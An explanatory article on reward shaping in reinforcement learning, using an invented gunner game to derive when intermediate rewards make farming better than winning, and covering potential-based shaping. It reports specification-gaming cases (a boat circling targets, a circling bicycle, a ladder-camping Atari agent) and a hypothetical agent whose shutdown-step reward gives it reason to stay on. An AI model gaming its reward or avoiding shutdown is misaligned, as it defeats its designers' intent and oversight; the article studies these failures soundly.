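# Reward shaping and the size of intermediate rewards in reinforcement learning

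## Rewards, returns and rewards for partial success

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models, and in each case someone has to decide what earns a reward and how large that reward is.

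Designers can base the reward solely on the outcome they want. *Reward Shaping*, an encyclopedia entry, calls this the "natural" reward and gives as examples a win or loss in a game and profit in a financial problem. Early in training, such outcomes can be so rare that the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress along the way, a practice called reward shaping. If these rewards are badly sized, the agent can learn an unwanted habit or fail to learn a useful one.

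### A gunner and a target

For example, in a small invented game, a gunner must sink a target ship. Sinking it ends the game and gives the final reward, W = 1. Each earlier hit gives an intermediate reward, h.

When the target is nearly sunk, the gunner has two options. It can sink the target, collect 1 and end the game, or it can score another hit that does not sink the target, collect h, and let the crew make repairs. Five steps later the target is nearly sunk again and the gunner has the same choice, so it can collect h every 5 steps for as long as it does not sink the target. The designer wants the target sunk, but whether sinking it gives the highest return depends on h.

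### States, policies and returns

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual formal model of such a problem, the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, s, which for the gunner is the condition of the target, and chooses an action, a. The environment then produces a reward, r = R(s, a), and a next state, s′, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, π(a | s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A gunner that finishes a nearly sunk target nine times in ten has π(finish | nearly sunk) = 0.9.

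The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. For the gunner, γ = 0.99, so a hit adds h to the return if it is scored now, about 0.95h if it is scored in 5 steps and about 0.90h if it is scored in 10. The return can also be written as Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, the present reward plus the discounted return from the next step, and learning algorithms rely heavily on this form.

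Murphy explains that discounting keeps the return finite when the interaction could go on for ever, and that it also favours speed. Without discounting, a gunner that never finished could collect an unlimited total from any positive h. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent 15 steps away and 0.84 to an agent 17 steps away. This value of γ can also be read as a 1 per cent chance that the game stops at each step, in which case the gunner can expect to play for about 100 steps. With γ = 0, the gunner would consider only the immediate reward and compare h with 1.

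Games usually involve some chance, so we compare average returns. The value of a state under a policy, V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, π], is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows the policy. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. An untrained agent does not know these values. Its current guess at Q(s, a) is called its value estimate, or Q-value.

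### Two ways of learning

Q-learning works on the value estimates. After each action the agent compares its old estimate with what has just happened, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose all of the gunner's estimates start at 0, α = 0.1 and h = 0.02. The gunner finishes a nearly sunk target and receives 1. The game is over, so there is no later return to add, and the estimate for finishing becomes 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1. In the next game, the gunner lands the hit that brings a damaged ship to the nearly sunk state. That hit earns 0.02, and the best estimate in the new state is now 0.1, so the estimate for the shot becomes 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.0119. Of this, 0.002 comes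 from the reward for the hit and 0.0099 from the expected reward for sinking the ship. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes chooses at random, so that it keeps trying the others.

Policy-gradient methods skip the comparison of estimates and adjust the policy itself, so that actions followed by a high return become more likely. In REINFORCE, the simplest of them, the policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers θ, and the update after an action is

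θ ← θ + α(G − b)∇log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction in which θ must move to make the action just taken more likely. G is the return that followed the action. The baseline, b, is typically an average of recent returns. The update makes the action more likely if G is above b and less likely if G is below it.

Suppose the gunner has two such numbers, a preference x for finishing and a preference y for taking another hit, and finishes with probability e^x / (e^x + e^y). Both preferences start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The gunner finishes and G = 1. With a baseline of 0.6, the return exceeds the baseline by 0.4. For a policy of this form, the gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the chosen action's preference and −0.5 for the other's. With α = 0.5, x moves to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 and y to −0.1, which raises the probability of finishing from 0.50 to 0.55.

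### Why a reward at the end is hard to learn from

Both rules need a nonzero reward before they can learn anything. Suppose that a fresh target escapes at the first miss, that three hits in a row leave it nearly sunk and unable to escape, and that an untrained gunner hits with one shot in ten. One game in ten contains a hit, but only one in a thousand reaches the state where the gunner can collect W. If h = 0, every reward in the other 999 games is 0. The Q-learner then moves an estimate of 0 towards a target of 0, and the policy-gradient learner, whose baseline is also 0, multiplies its update by 0.

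Learning is slow because sinkings are rare and because their reward takes several games to affect the estimates for earlier shots. When the gunner first sinks a ship, one-step Q-learning changes only the estimate for the finishing shot. The estimate for the third hit rises only when the gunner next makes that hit, the estimate for the second hit only after that, and the estimate for the opening shot last. With α = 0.1, the first changes to these estimates, in order, are 0.1, 0.0099, 0.00098 and 0.000097. The opening shot's estimate therefore stays at zero until the fourth game at the earliest, counting from the game with the first sinking.

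The same delay causes a different problem for a policy-gradient learner, which credits the final reward to every earlier action, including wasted shots. It must average over many games to separate the actions that helped from those that did not. In a game of 100 steps, the final reward still adds 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 to the return of the opening shot, but that return also depends on the outcomes of all the later decisions.

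If each hit is rewarded, the agent receives its first reward after about ten games instead of about a thousand, and receives it on the same step as the hit. Rewards can also increase gradually. Murphy describes rewards that grow with the similarity between the current state and the goal. For example, the similarity can be measured between numerical encodings of a camera image and of a sentence that describes what the robot should achieve.

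### From pigeons to robots

Shaping began as a method of animal training and came out of a Second World War project in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to get pigeons to steer missiles. Skinner recalled in *Pigeons in a Pelican* that each bird faced a screen showing an image of the target and occasionally earned a few grains for pecking at it. In 1943, on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill, he and his students Keller Breland and Norman Guttman taught a pigeon to bowl by rewarding it for successive steps towards swiping a small wooden ball with its beak. They delivered the rewards by hand, whereas in Skinner's earlier experiments the apparatus had always delivered the food. Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, treats the episode as the moment when Skinner discovered shaping. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (2022) reproduces Skinner's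 recollection that the result "amazed us" and that Breland gave up a promising career in psychology to train animals commercially.

Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* dates the first appearance of the word "shaping" in print to 1951, in Skinner's *How to Teach Animals*, a short guide for amateurs. In Skinner's example, a trainer teaches a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose. The trainer first rewards any movement, then rewards only turns towards the cupboard, then only steps closer to it, and then only movements that bring the nose near the handle. Behaviour analysts call this the differential reinforcement of successive approximations.

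Much of the article is about quantity and timing. A delay of even one second spoils much of a reward's effect, so the trainer uses a click that the dog has learned to associate with food. The pieces of food should be so small that 30 or 40 of them hardly reduce the dog's hunger. If the trainer withholds food too long at an early stage, the dog may stop facing the cupboard. And a dog that has learned to touch the handle will go on touching it for as long as it stays hungry, so Skinner told the trainer to stop paying for that behaviour before teaching another. He was, to be fair, extrapolating: Peterson thinks that he had probably never trained a dog this way when he wrote it. *LOOK* magazine called his bluff in 1952 with a Dalmatian named Agnes, and within twenty minutes he had her running up a wall. (Dalmatians, as Peterson adds, like to jump.)

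In Skinner's procedure, the trainer keeps raising the standard, so a movement that earned food a minute ago soon earns nothing. The gunner's reward differs because h never changes, and a program doesn't become sated with it.

Robot researchers took up the idea in the 1990s. Colombetti and Dorigo (1994), in *Robot shaping*, used reinforcement learning to "shape" simulated and real robots towards a behaviour chosen in advance. The results were best when both the robot's control architecture and the order of training matched the structure of that behaviour. They used "shaping" to mean the whole training programme, of which rewards were one part. Mataric (1994), in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, focused on the rewards themselves. Robot learning of that period also used "progress estimators", which reward a robot for getting nearer to a goal. In one experiment that used them, four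 mobile robots learned to forage. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal, using ideas they credited to behavioural psychology.

By then, "shaping" had usually come to mean only the small added rewards, which designers mostly chose by hand. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) tried to avoid hand-picking them by having an agent practise on a series of easier tasks and learn from those to predict intermediate rewards for harder ones.

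### What the size of a reward changes

The size of a reward helps determine which policy is best. With h = 0, the best policy is to finish a nearly sunk target. With h = 1, another hit gives the same reward as sinking the ship and leaves more hits to come, so the best policy is never to win. The break-even size is somewhere between the two, and above it farming (repeating the hit for its reward) is better than finishing. This follows from the game and its rewards, so it would also hold for a player who could calculate everything in advance and had nothing to learn.

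The size of the rewards also affects how much each experience changes the learner. Multiplying W and h by ten makes every return ten times larger, so the ranking of policies and the best policy stay the same. But in the policy-gradient step above, the return is now 10 and the baseline 6, so the preferences move to 1 and −1, and a single game raises the probability of finishing from 0.50 to 0.88 instead of 0.55. If the gunner had happened to take another hit instead and received the same return, the policy would have moved just as far in the other direction.

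Q-learning is less sensitive to the scale of rewards, at least in its simplest form. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every estimate by ten, so a gunner that starts with all estimates at zero and picks the highest one chooses exactly as before. Scale matters when something else in the learner keeps a fixed size, such as starting estimates above zero or a bonus for acting at random.

Raising h alone changes both the game and how the gunner learns, which can make the resulting behaviour hard to diagnose. A gunner that keeps hitting but never sinks anything may have found the best policy under its rewards. The designer then has to lower h relative to W, or reward progress in a way that the gunner cannot exploit by repeating hits. Alternatively, sinking may still be the better policy, but the gunner settled into hitting before it learned how much reward a sinking brings. In that case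 the rewards may be fine, and the gunner needs smaller updates or more exploration.

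## How large an intermediate reward can be before winning stops being best

A gunner that finishes a nearly sunk target earns W. If it farms instead and scores a hit every k steps for ever, each hit adds γᵏ times as much to the return as the one before:

h + γᵏh + γ²ᵏh + … = h / (1 − γᵏ)

Farming gives the higher return when this sum is larger than W, which happens when

h > W(1 − γᵏ)

The right-hand side is the break-even size. With W = 1, k = 5 and γ = 0.99, it is 1 − 0.951 = 0.049, so if a hit earns a twentieth as much as a sinking, the best policy is never to sink anything.

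Considering a single decision gives the same limit. If the gunner puts off the sinking for one round of repairs, it collects h now and W five steps later, for a discounted total of h + γ⁵W. That beats sinking the ship now for W when h is larger than W(1 − γ⁵). In general, the limit is the value the final reward loses by arriving k steps late. The gunner faces the same decision again five steps later, so if waiting is better the first time, it is better every time.

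The gunner can't do better by farming for a while and then winning. Taking n hits and then finishing gives a weighted average of the return from farming for ever and the return from finishing now, so one of those two extremes is always at least as good. The best policy switches abruptly from one to the other as h increases. At h = 0.048, farming for ever returns 0.98 and the gunner should finish now, but at h = 0.050 it returns 1.02 and the gunner should never finish. Between these two values of h, the best available return rises by only 2 per cent, while the win rate falls from 100 per cent to zero.

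The calculation also helps diagnose why a gunner farms. If it does so at h = 0.03, farming does not maximise its reward, so the cause must be in how it learned, such as lock-in on an early habit.

### What raises and lowers the limit

The break-even size depends on how patient the agent is and how quickly it can repeat the partial success. For a final reward of 1, the formula gives these limits:

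| Steps between hits | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.049 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.878 | 0.182 | 0.020 |

When γ is close to 1, the limit is roughly k(1 − γ)W, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts it about tenfold. An intermediate reward of 0.02 that was safe at γ = 0.99 is then four times the limit. But long tasks often need the higher γ, because it discounts distant rewards less. A final reward of 1 that is 500 steps away is worth 0.007 at γ = 0.99 and 0.61 at γ = 0.999.

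At the other extreme, γ = 0, the limit is W itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) describes work, including Dorigo and Colombetti's on robots, in which trainers deliberately used this setting and gave rewards as immediate verdicts on the last action. Such an agent has no reason to farm, but it also learns nothing from a final reward that arrives later, so the trainer has to judge every step.

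Chance also affects the limit. If the target escapes during one round of repairs in ten, the gunner gets the next hit only nine times in ten, and the limit rises from 0.049 to 1 − 0.9 × 0.951 = 0.144. If instead the finishing shot works only half the time and the target otherwise escapes, finishing is worth 0.5 and the limit falls to 0.025. Designers add intermediate rewards mainly where final success is rare, so they should expect the lower limit more often than the higher one.

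Some designers do not discount rewards and instead stop the game after a fixed time. If there is time for N more hits, hitting until the end earns Nh, which beats finishing at once when h > W/N. For 20 hits, the limit is again 0.05. This limit applies to a gunner that must choose between finishing at once and hitting until the end, and cannot switch later. A gunner that can see how much time is left does better by taking 19 hits and sinking the target with the last shot, which earns W + 19h. This is the best plan for any h between 0 and W, so the gunner still wins, but as late as possible.

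### A bicycle, a ball and a boat

The best-known cases of farming date from the 1990s and 2010s. The earliest with a published experiment is Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle-riding agent. In one version of the experiment, the agent earned a reward for moving towards the goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Later accounts disagree about where the bicycle circled. *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, an online list of such cases, describes tiny circles near the start. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes small circles near the goal, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes the agent circling the goal itself at varying distances. The accounts agree on the flaw that explains the circling: the reward counted movement towards the goal but not movement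 away from it. If the bicycle rides in a circle ten metres across, with the goal outside it, each lap brings it ten metres nearer to the goal and then takes it ten metres away again. Ten laps therefore earn as much as a direct ride from 100 metres away, and the bicycle can earn more by continuing to circle.

Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got their bicycle to the goal. Penalizing it for moving away from the goal at the same rate as it was rewarded for moving closer would have cancelled the gain from each lap. Potential-based shaping is built on this idea, and *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to rewards that lack this property.

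The soccer robot example is less well documented. David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a robot for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. According to Forbes and colleagues, who cite Ng and colleagues, the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly. The original source is a personal communication to Stuart Russell, one of Ng's co-authors, so there are no reward sizes or training curves to check. The arithmetic makes the story plausible, though. For a robot that touches the ball every second step, with γ = 0.99, the break-even size is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. If a goal earned 1, a reward of more than about 0.02 per touch would have made vibrating better than an immediate, certain goal.

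The best-documented case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players try to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing and had included the game in an internal racing benchmark.

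The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after being knocked over. It turned in a wide circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

The boat's rewards were the game's own points, not a shaping reward chosen by OpenAI. If targets are the only source of points, halving the value of every target also halves the score for a normal lap, so circling still scores 20 per cent more. The designer therefore has to add a reward for finishing, and the break-even calculation gives its minimum size. OpenAI also proposed training the agent to imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish, or having people judge the agent's play. It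 thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough.

DeepMind (2020) collected around 60 examples of what it calls specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Farming intermediate rewards is only one way to do this. Sutton and Barto advised against rewarding subgoals in their standard 1998 textbook, before most of these examples appeared, because an agent might find a way to achieve the subgoals without achieving the real goal.

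### Three states and a long wait

A win ends the gunner's game for good, but in many tasks a new round follows, and winning delays the agent's next chance to earn reward. Marklund and colleagues built a small example around this delay to find out how badly things can go when the reward for a means to the goal is only slightly wrong.

They distinguish a terminal goal, which people want for itself, from an instrumental goal, which they want because it leads to something else. The example has one of each, and a "common" state in which the agent spends most of its time. In every state the agent can choose to move or to stay:

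| State | True reward per step | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | It reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε and otherwise remains | It remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | It reaches the terminal goal | It remains |
| Terminal goal | M, a large number | It returns to the common state | It returns to the common state |

The measure of success is the average undiscounted reward per step over an unlimited run. The paper's diagrams use ε = 1/15 and M = 20. With these values, an agent that always moves waits an average of 15 steps in the common state, spends one step at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal, and starts again. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 every 17 steps, or 1.12 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst possible is −1 per step, which an agent gets by moving to the instrumental goal and staying there.

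Now let the designer reward the instrumental goal with x per step instead of −1. An agent that stays there earns x on every step. An agent that keeps moving earns x + 20 every 17 steps. Staying is better when 17x > x + 20, so the break-even size is 20/16 = 1.25. For any ε and M the limit is

x > εM / (1 + ε)

This is the W/N rule from the game with a clock. By going for the terminal goal, the agent gives up 16 further payments of x, and M has to make up for them. If ε is 0.01, it gives up 101 payments, and the limit on x is less than 1 per cent of M. In the paper's example the payment is M/20, which by this formula is large enough to stop the agent from going for the terminal goal whenever ε is below 1/19.

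The gunner collects W only once, so its break-even size falls towards zero as γ approaches 1. The limit here differs because there is always another M to collect, and even a perfectly patient agent will leave the instrumental goal if x is small enough.

### Mixing reward with value

A designer rarely picks x at random. The instrumental goal seems to deserve a reward because it is a promising place to be, or in other words because its value is high. Marklund and colleagues call the resulting mistake conflation, and define it as a blend of the true reward r with the value V* that each state has under the best policy:

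r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

Here r̂ is the reward the agent receives, and β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. At β = 0 the agent receives the true reward, and at β = 1 it receives the value of each state as if that were a reward. The full definition also allows this blend to be scaled by a positive factor and shifted by a constant, neither of which affects the ranking of policies here. Since the runs never end, V* counts only the amounts by which future rewards exceed or fall short of the best long-run average.

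In the example with ε = 1/15 and M = 20, setting the common state's value to 0 gives the instrumental goal a value of 16.8 and the terminal goal 18.9. The instrumental goal costs 1 per step, yet it is worth nearly as much as the terminal goal because it is one move away from it. A small share of 16.8 is soon larger than that cost:

| β | Reward at the instrumental goal | Average if the agent stays there | Average if it always moves | True average under the better choice |
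|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.26 | −1.00 |

As β rises past about 0.13, the agent switches from behaving perfectly to following the worst policy in this environment, with no gradual decline for a designer to notice.

Marklund and colleagues explain the jump geometrically. A policy determines the share of time that the agent spends in each state, and the possible shares form a triangle. At one corner the agent stays in the common state, at another it stays at the instrumental goal, and at the third it always moves. The average reward is a weighted sum of the shares, so some corner is always a best choice. As β grows, the best corner stays the same until β reaches a particular value, where another corner becomes best. When ε is small, the triangle is very flat because no policy can spend much time at the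 terminal goal, and a small change in the rewards is enough to change which corner is best.

Their Theorem 1 extends this to any degree of conflation. For any minimum conflation β above zero, every policy that maximises r̂ has a true average reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof works whenever ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², so for a conflation of 10 per cent it requires ε below 0.033 and M above 900. These conditions are much stricter than necessary, as the switch at 13 per cent with M = 20 shows. With ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000, the same calculation gives a switch at about 1.1 per cent.

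A larger final reward M makes the agent less likely to pursue it because M also raises the value of the neighboring state, the instrumental goal. That state is worth more than the common state by the best average reward multiplied by the expected wait of 1/ε steps. An agent that stays there collects a fraction β of this difference on every step, or about β/ε times the best average reward. Once M is large enough for the cost of 1 to be negligible, staying is better when β is greater than roughly ε. Raising the final reward works well against farming if the intermediate reward stays fixed, but fails if the designer sets the intermediate reward as a share of the value that the final reward creates.

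### How people's judgements bring value into the reward

A hand-written reward can conflate the two whenever it rewards progress. Marklund and colleagues focus more on rewards learned from people's choices. In the usual method, a person picks the better of two short stretches of behaviour, and a program looks for a reward function that explains the choices. This method assumes that people compare the rewards within each stretch, but people also look ahead and may prefer the stretch that ends in a more promising position.

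The paper models a person who adds the value of the final state to the rewards already received, and assumes that each comparison covers a single transition from the same starting state. With unlimited data connecting all the states, the learned reward then equals V* plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). In the three-state example, this reward leads to the worst policy for every ε between 0 and 1 as long as M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only 1.08 when ε = 1/15. Longer stretches contain more of the true reward, so the learned function becomes a mixture of reward and value, but by Theorem 1 a mixture can be enough to cause the same failure.

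This result depends on how the person is modeled. Someone who judged only what had already happened would not cause the problem, but real people presumably do so only some of the time. In support of its model, the paper cites earlier experiments, including work by Ho and colleagues in 2015, which found that people often give feedback on how good an action is compared with the best one available. A program that treats such feedback as immediate reward can learn to remain in states that earn nothing.

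### Where the danger is greatest

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation. The agent can visit high-reward states only rarely, and it can often visit other states that have high value but whose own reward is well below average. The three-state example has both properties by construction. The gunner's game comes close, because the gunner can sink a target only once but can return to a nearly sunk target every five steps.

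Atari games that Ibarz and colleagues used in 2018 to train agents on learned rewards provide evidence from less artificial environments. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key that it needed to complete the level. Completing the level ended the game, so the agent could reach the goal only once, but it could stay at the top of the ladder for any length of time. The learned reward function rewarded it for being there, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

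In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding, and collected learned reward instead of game points. Sometimes it jumped towards the suspect and missed. The authors think the reward function probably gave credit for almost catching him, which they regard as a separate fault from conflation. Both games fit the proposed explanation, but they do not test it. A test would vary β, or the ease of returning to the goal, and keep everything else the same.

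The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist that treats patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, first for a minute and then for longer. A reward for each short abstention would favour endless short abstentions, because a cured patient leaves and earns the therapist nothing more. In a second hypothetical case, people want an agent to shut down, and its reward function gives credit for steps towards shutdown. The agent then has a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

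Theorem 1 covers only the constructed example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to later work and say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of r and V*. The theorem shows that a slight error can be disastrous, but how often this happens in practice is still an open question.

### When a partial success cannot be repeated

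The results so far depend on the agent being able to earn the same reward repeatedly. Suppose instead that the ship has four spots the gunner can hit without sinking it, and each earns h only once. Each hit still delays the sinking by five steps, so the break-even size for one detour is still 0.049. But after four hits the gunner has no intermediate rewards left to earn, so it sinks the ship at most 20 steps late, even at h = 10.

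A one-off reward becomes more dangerous when collecting it rules out the win. If the gunner has only four shells left, hitting all four spots leaves none to sink the ship. The four hits together are worth h(1 + 0.951 + 0.904 + 0.860) = 3.72h, so this policy beats an immediate sinking once h exceeds 0.27. That limit is still more than five times the one for hits that the gunner can repeat indefinitely. Rewarding each hit only once is therefore one of the simplest protections against farming.

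## Potential-based shaping: intermediate rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewarding each hit only once stops the gunner from farming rewards, but the gunner then earns nothing for hitting a ship again after the crew has repaired it. The designer can instead reward every hit and penalize the gunner whenever repairs undo the damage. Ng and colleagues worked out in 1999 how large the penalty must be to leave the best policy unchanged.

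Their method starts with a potential, Φ, a number that the designer gives to each state to say how promising it is. On every step the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping gives the agent an extra reward at each step, equal to the discounted potential of the state it enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a policy is best with these extra rewards exactly when it is best without them. This holds even when the potential is large or wrong. A designer who gives the highest potential to the least promising states may slow the agent down, but does not change the best policy.

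### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its shaping rewards, each discounted by the time it arrives, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. After N steps only two terms remain:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

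If the game has ended, the first term is zero, provided the designer gives end states a potential of zero. If the game never ends, γᴺ shrinks towards zero, and so does the term as long as Φ is bounded. Either way, shaping changes the return from G to G − Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence the state it starts from, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

The same sum applies from any later state, which gives

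Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ is the value with shaping. All the actions in a state lose the same Φ(s), so their ranking stays as it was. Ng and colleagues reached this equation by another route, subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the recursive equation that the best values satisfy. The shift is the same for good and bad policies, so a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best without shaping also falls 0.05 short with it. Without discounting, the proof needs one more assumption, that every policy eventually reaches the end of the game.

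The idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning. *Reward Shaping* credits Porteus with an earlier version in 1975.

### Farming under a potential

Let a nearly sunk target have a potential of 0.30, and let another hit raise it to 0.40 until the crew completes its repairs. With γ = 0.99, one round of farming then earns these shaping rewards:

| Step | Event | Potential before and after | Shaping reward |
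|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gunner hits the target | 0.30, 0.40 | 0.096 |
| 2 to 4 | The crew works on the repairs | 0.40, 0.40 | −0.004 each |
| 5 | The crew completes the repairs | 0.40, 0.30 | −0.103 |

The hit earns 0.096, about twice the break-even size for a reward the gunner keeps. By the end of the round, the gunner has lost all of that and a little more, leaving a discounted total of −0.0147. In general, a loop of k steps that starts and ends in a state with potential Φ earns −(1 − γᵏ)Φ, whatever the potentials of the states in between.

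Sinking the target also costs the gunner its potential, so the winning shot earns 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. That looks like a penalty for winning, but the gunner loses the same 0.30 under every policy:

| Policy from the nearly sunk state | Return without shaping | Return with shaping | Return with all potentials ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink the target now | 1.000 | 0.700 | −2.000 |
| Hit once more, then sink it | 0.951 | 0.651 | −2.049 |
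| Keep hitting for ever | 0 | −0.300 | −3.000 |

Sinking now beats one more round by 0.049 in every column, however large Φ is.

Potentials can also be negative, for example when a designer uses minus the distance to a goal. If the nearly sunk target has a potential of −0.30, each round of farming earns 0.0147 in shaping rewards, and farming for ever earns a discounted total of 0.30. Sinking the target earns the same 0.30 immediately, plus the final reward, so it is still the better policy.

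Ng and colleagues suggested using an estimate of V\*, the value of each state under the best policy, as the potential. Marklund and colleagues showed that an agent rewarded with V\* itself can end up following the worst policy available. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it rewards the change in value. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, which has no discounting, an agent that stays at the instrumental goal would receive an extra reward of Φ − Φ = 0 on each step. Its average reward would still be −1, and the average for an agent that always moves would still be 1.12.

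### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward does not have the potential-based form, then for some combination of transition probabilities and ordinary rewards, it makes a worse policy look best. *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, points out that the converse shows only that such a combination exists, so the added reward may be harmless in a particular environment.

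For example, a fixed reward of 0.03 per hit is not potential-based, because the gunner never gives any of it back, but sinking the ship is still best because the reward is below the break-even size of 0.049. If the crew could repair the ship in one step, a round of farming would take two steps instead of five, the break-even size would fall to 0.020, and the same reward would make farming best. A designer who uses a fixed reward therefore has to know the repair time, the discount factor and the chance of a hit. With a potential, the designer needs only the discount factor of these, because it appears in the shaping reward.

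*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) showed that potential-based shaping remains the only addition guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, even when the designer knows certain kinds of facts about how actions change the state. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) replaced the hand-built counterexamples of earlier proofs with a linear program that can generate any number of them.

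### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

The size of Φ can't change the best policy, but it can change how the agent learns it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) shows that, for Q-learning, shaping with Φ has the same effect as adding Φ to the initial Q-values.

Imagine two Q-learners that have the same experiences. The first receives shaping rewards. The second receives only ordinary rewards, but its starting estimate for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s). When they move from s to s′, the first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

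r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and the second in proportion to

r + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same terms in a different order, so both learners make the same correction. Their estimates still differ by Φ(s), and the same argument applies at the next step.

Suppose that in the nearly sunk state, the first gunner's estimates start at 0 and the second's at 0.30. Both then sink the target, with α = 0.1. The first gunner's estimate for sinking rises to 0.1 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.07, and the second's rises to 0.30 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.37. Their estimates for taking another hit remain 0 and 0.30, so both gunners now rate sinking 0.07 higher than taking another hit. Learners that choose actions by comparing estimates within a state therefore behave identically in the two cases. Most learners choose this way, including those that pick the action with the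 highest estimate and occasionally act at random.

A designer whose agent keeps a separate estimate for every state and action can therefore leave the rewards unchanged and set the starting estimates to Φ. Wiewiora thought that shaping might still be useful when there are too many states to store separate estimates, since a designer can't always set a neural network's starting estimates directly. The equivalence also means that a badly chosen potential can slow learning, as bad starting estimates can. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that even V\*, the apparently ideal potential, speeds learning only if the agent's estimates start at suitable values.

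*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict because the two learners must have the same sequence of experiences. That objection seems too strong, since the learners choose each action with the same probabilities and are therefore equally likely to generate any given sequence. The equivalence also requires a separate estimate for every state and action, which is a much more serious restriction.

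A policy-gradient learner has no table of estimates to start from, but the cancellation has a similar effect. Shaping changes the return after an action in state s from G to G − Φ(s), so the update becomes

θ ← θ + α(G − Φ(s) − b)∇log π(a | s)

The potential acts as a state-dependent addition to the baseline. It changes how far each update moves the policy, but not the average direction of learning across the actions the agent might take.

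### When the game stops with potential left over

The proof holds only if the potential is zero in every state where the game ends. Otherwise the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the return, and the agent's choices affect both the final state s_N and the step N at which the game ends.

In an example from Grześ, two actions are available in a state with potential 0, and both end the game. The first gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with potential 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and leads to a state with potential 10. Shaping changes these rewards to 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the worse action gets the higher reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. Nearly every discount factor in use is above that threshold.

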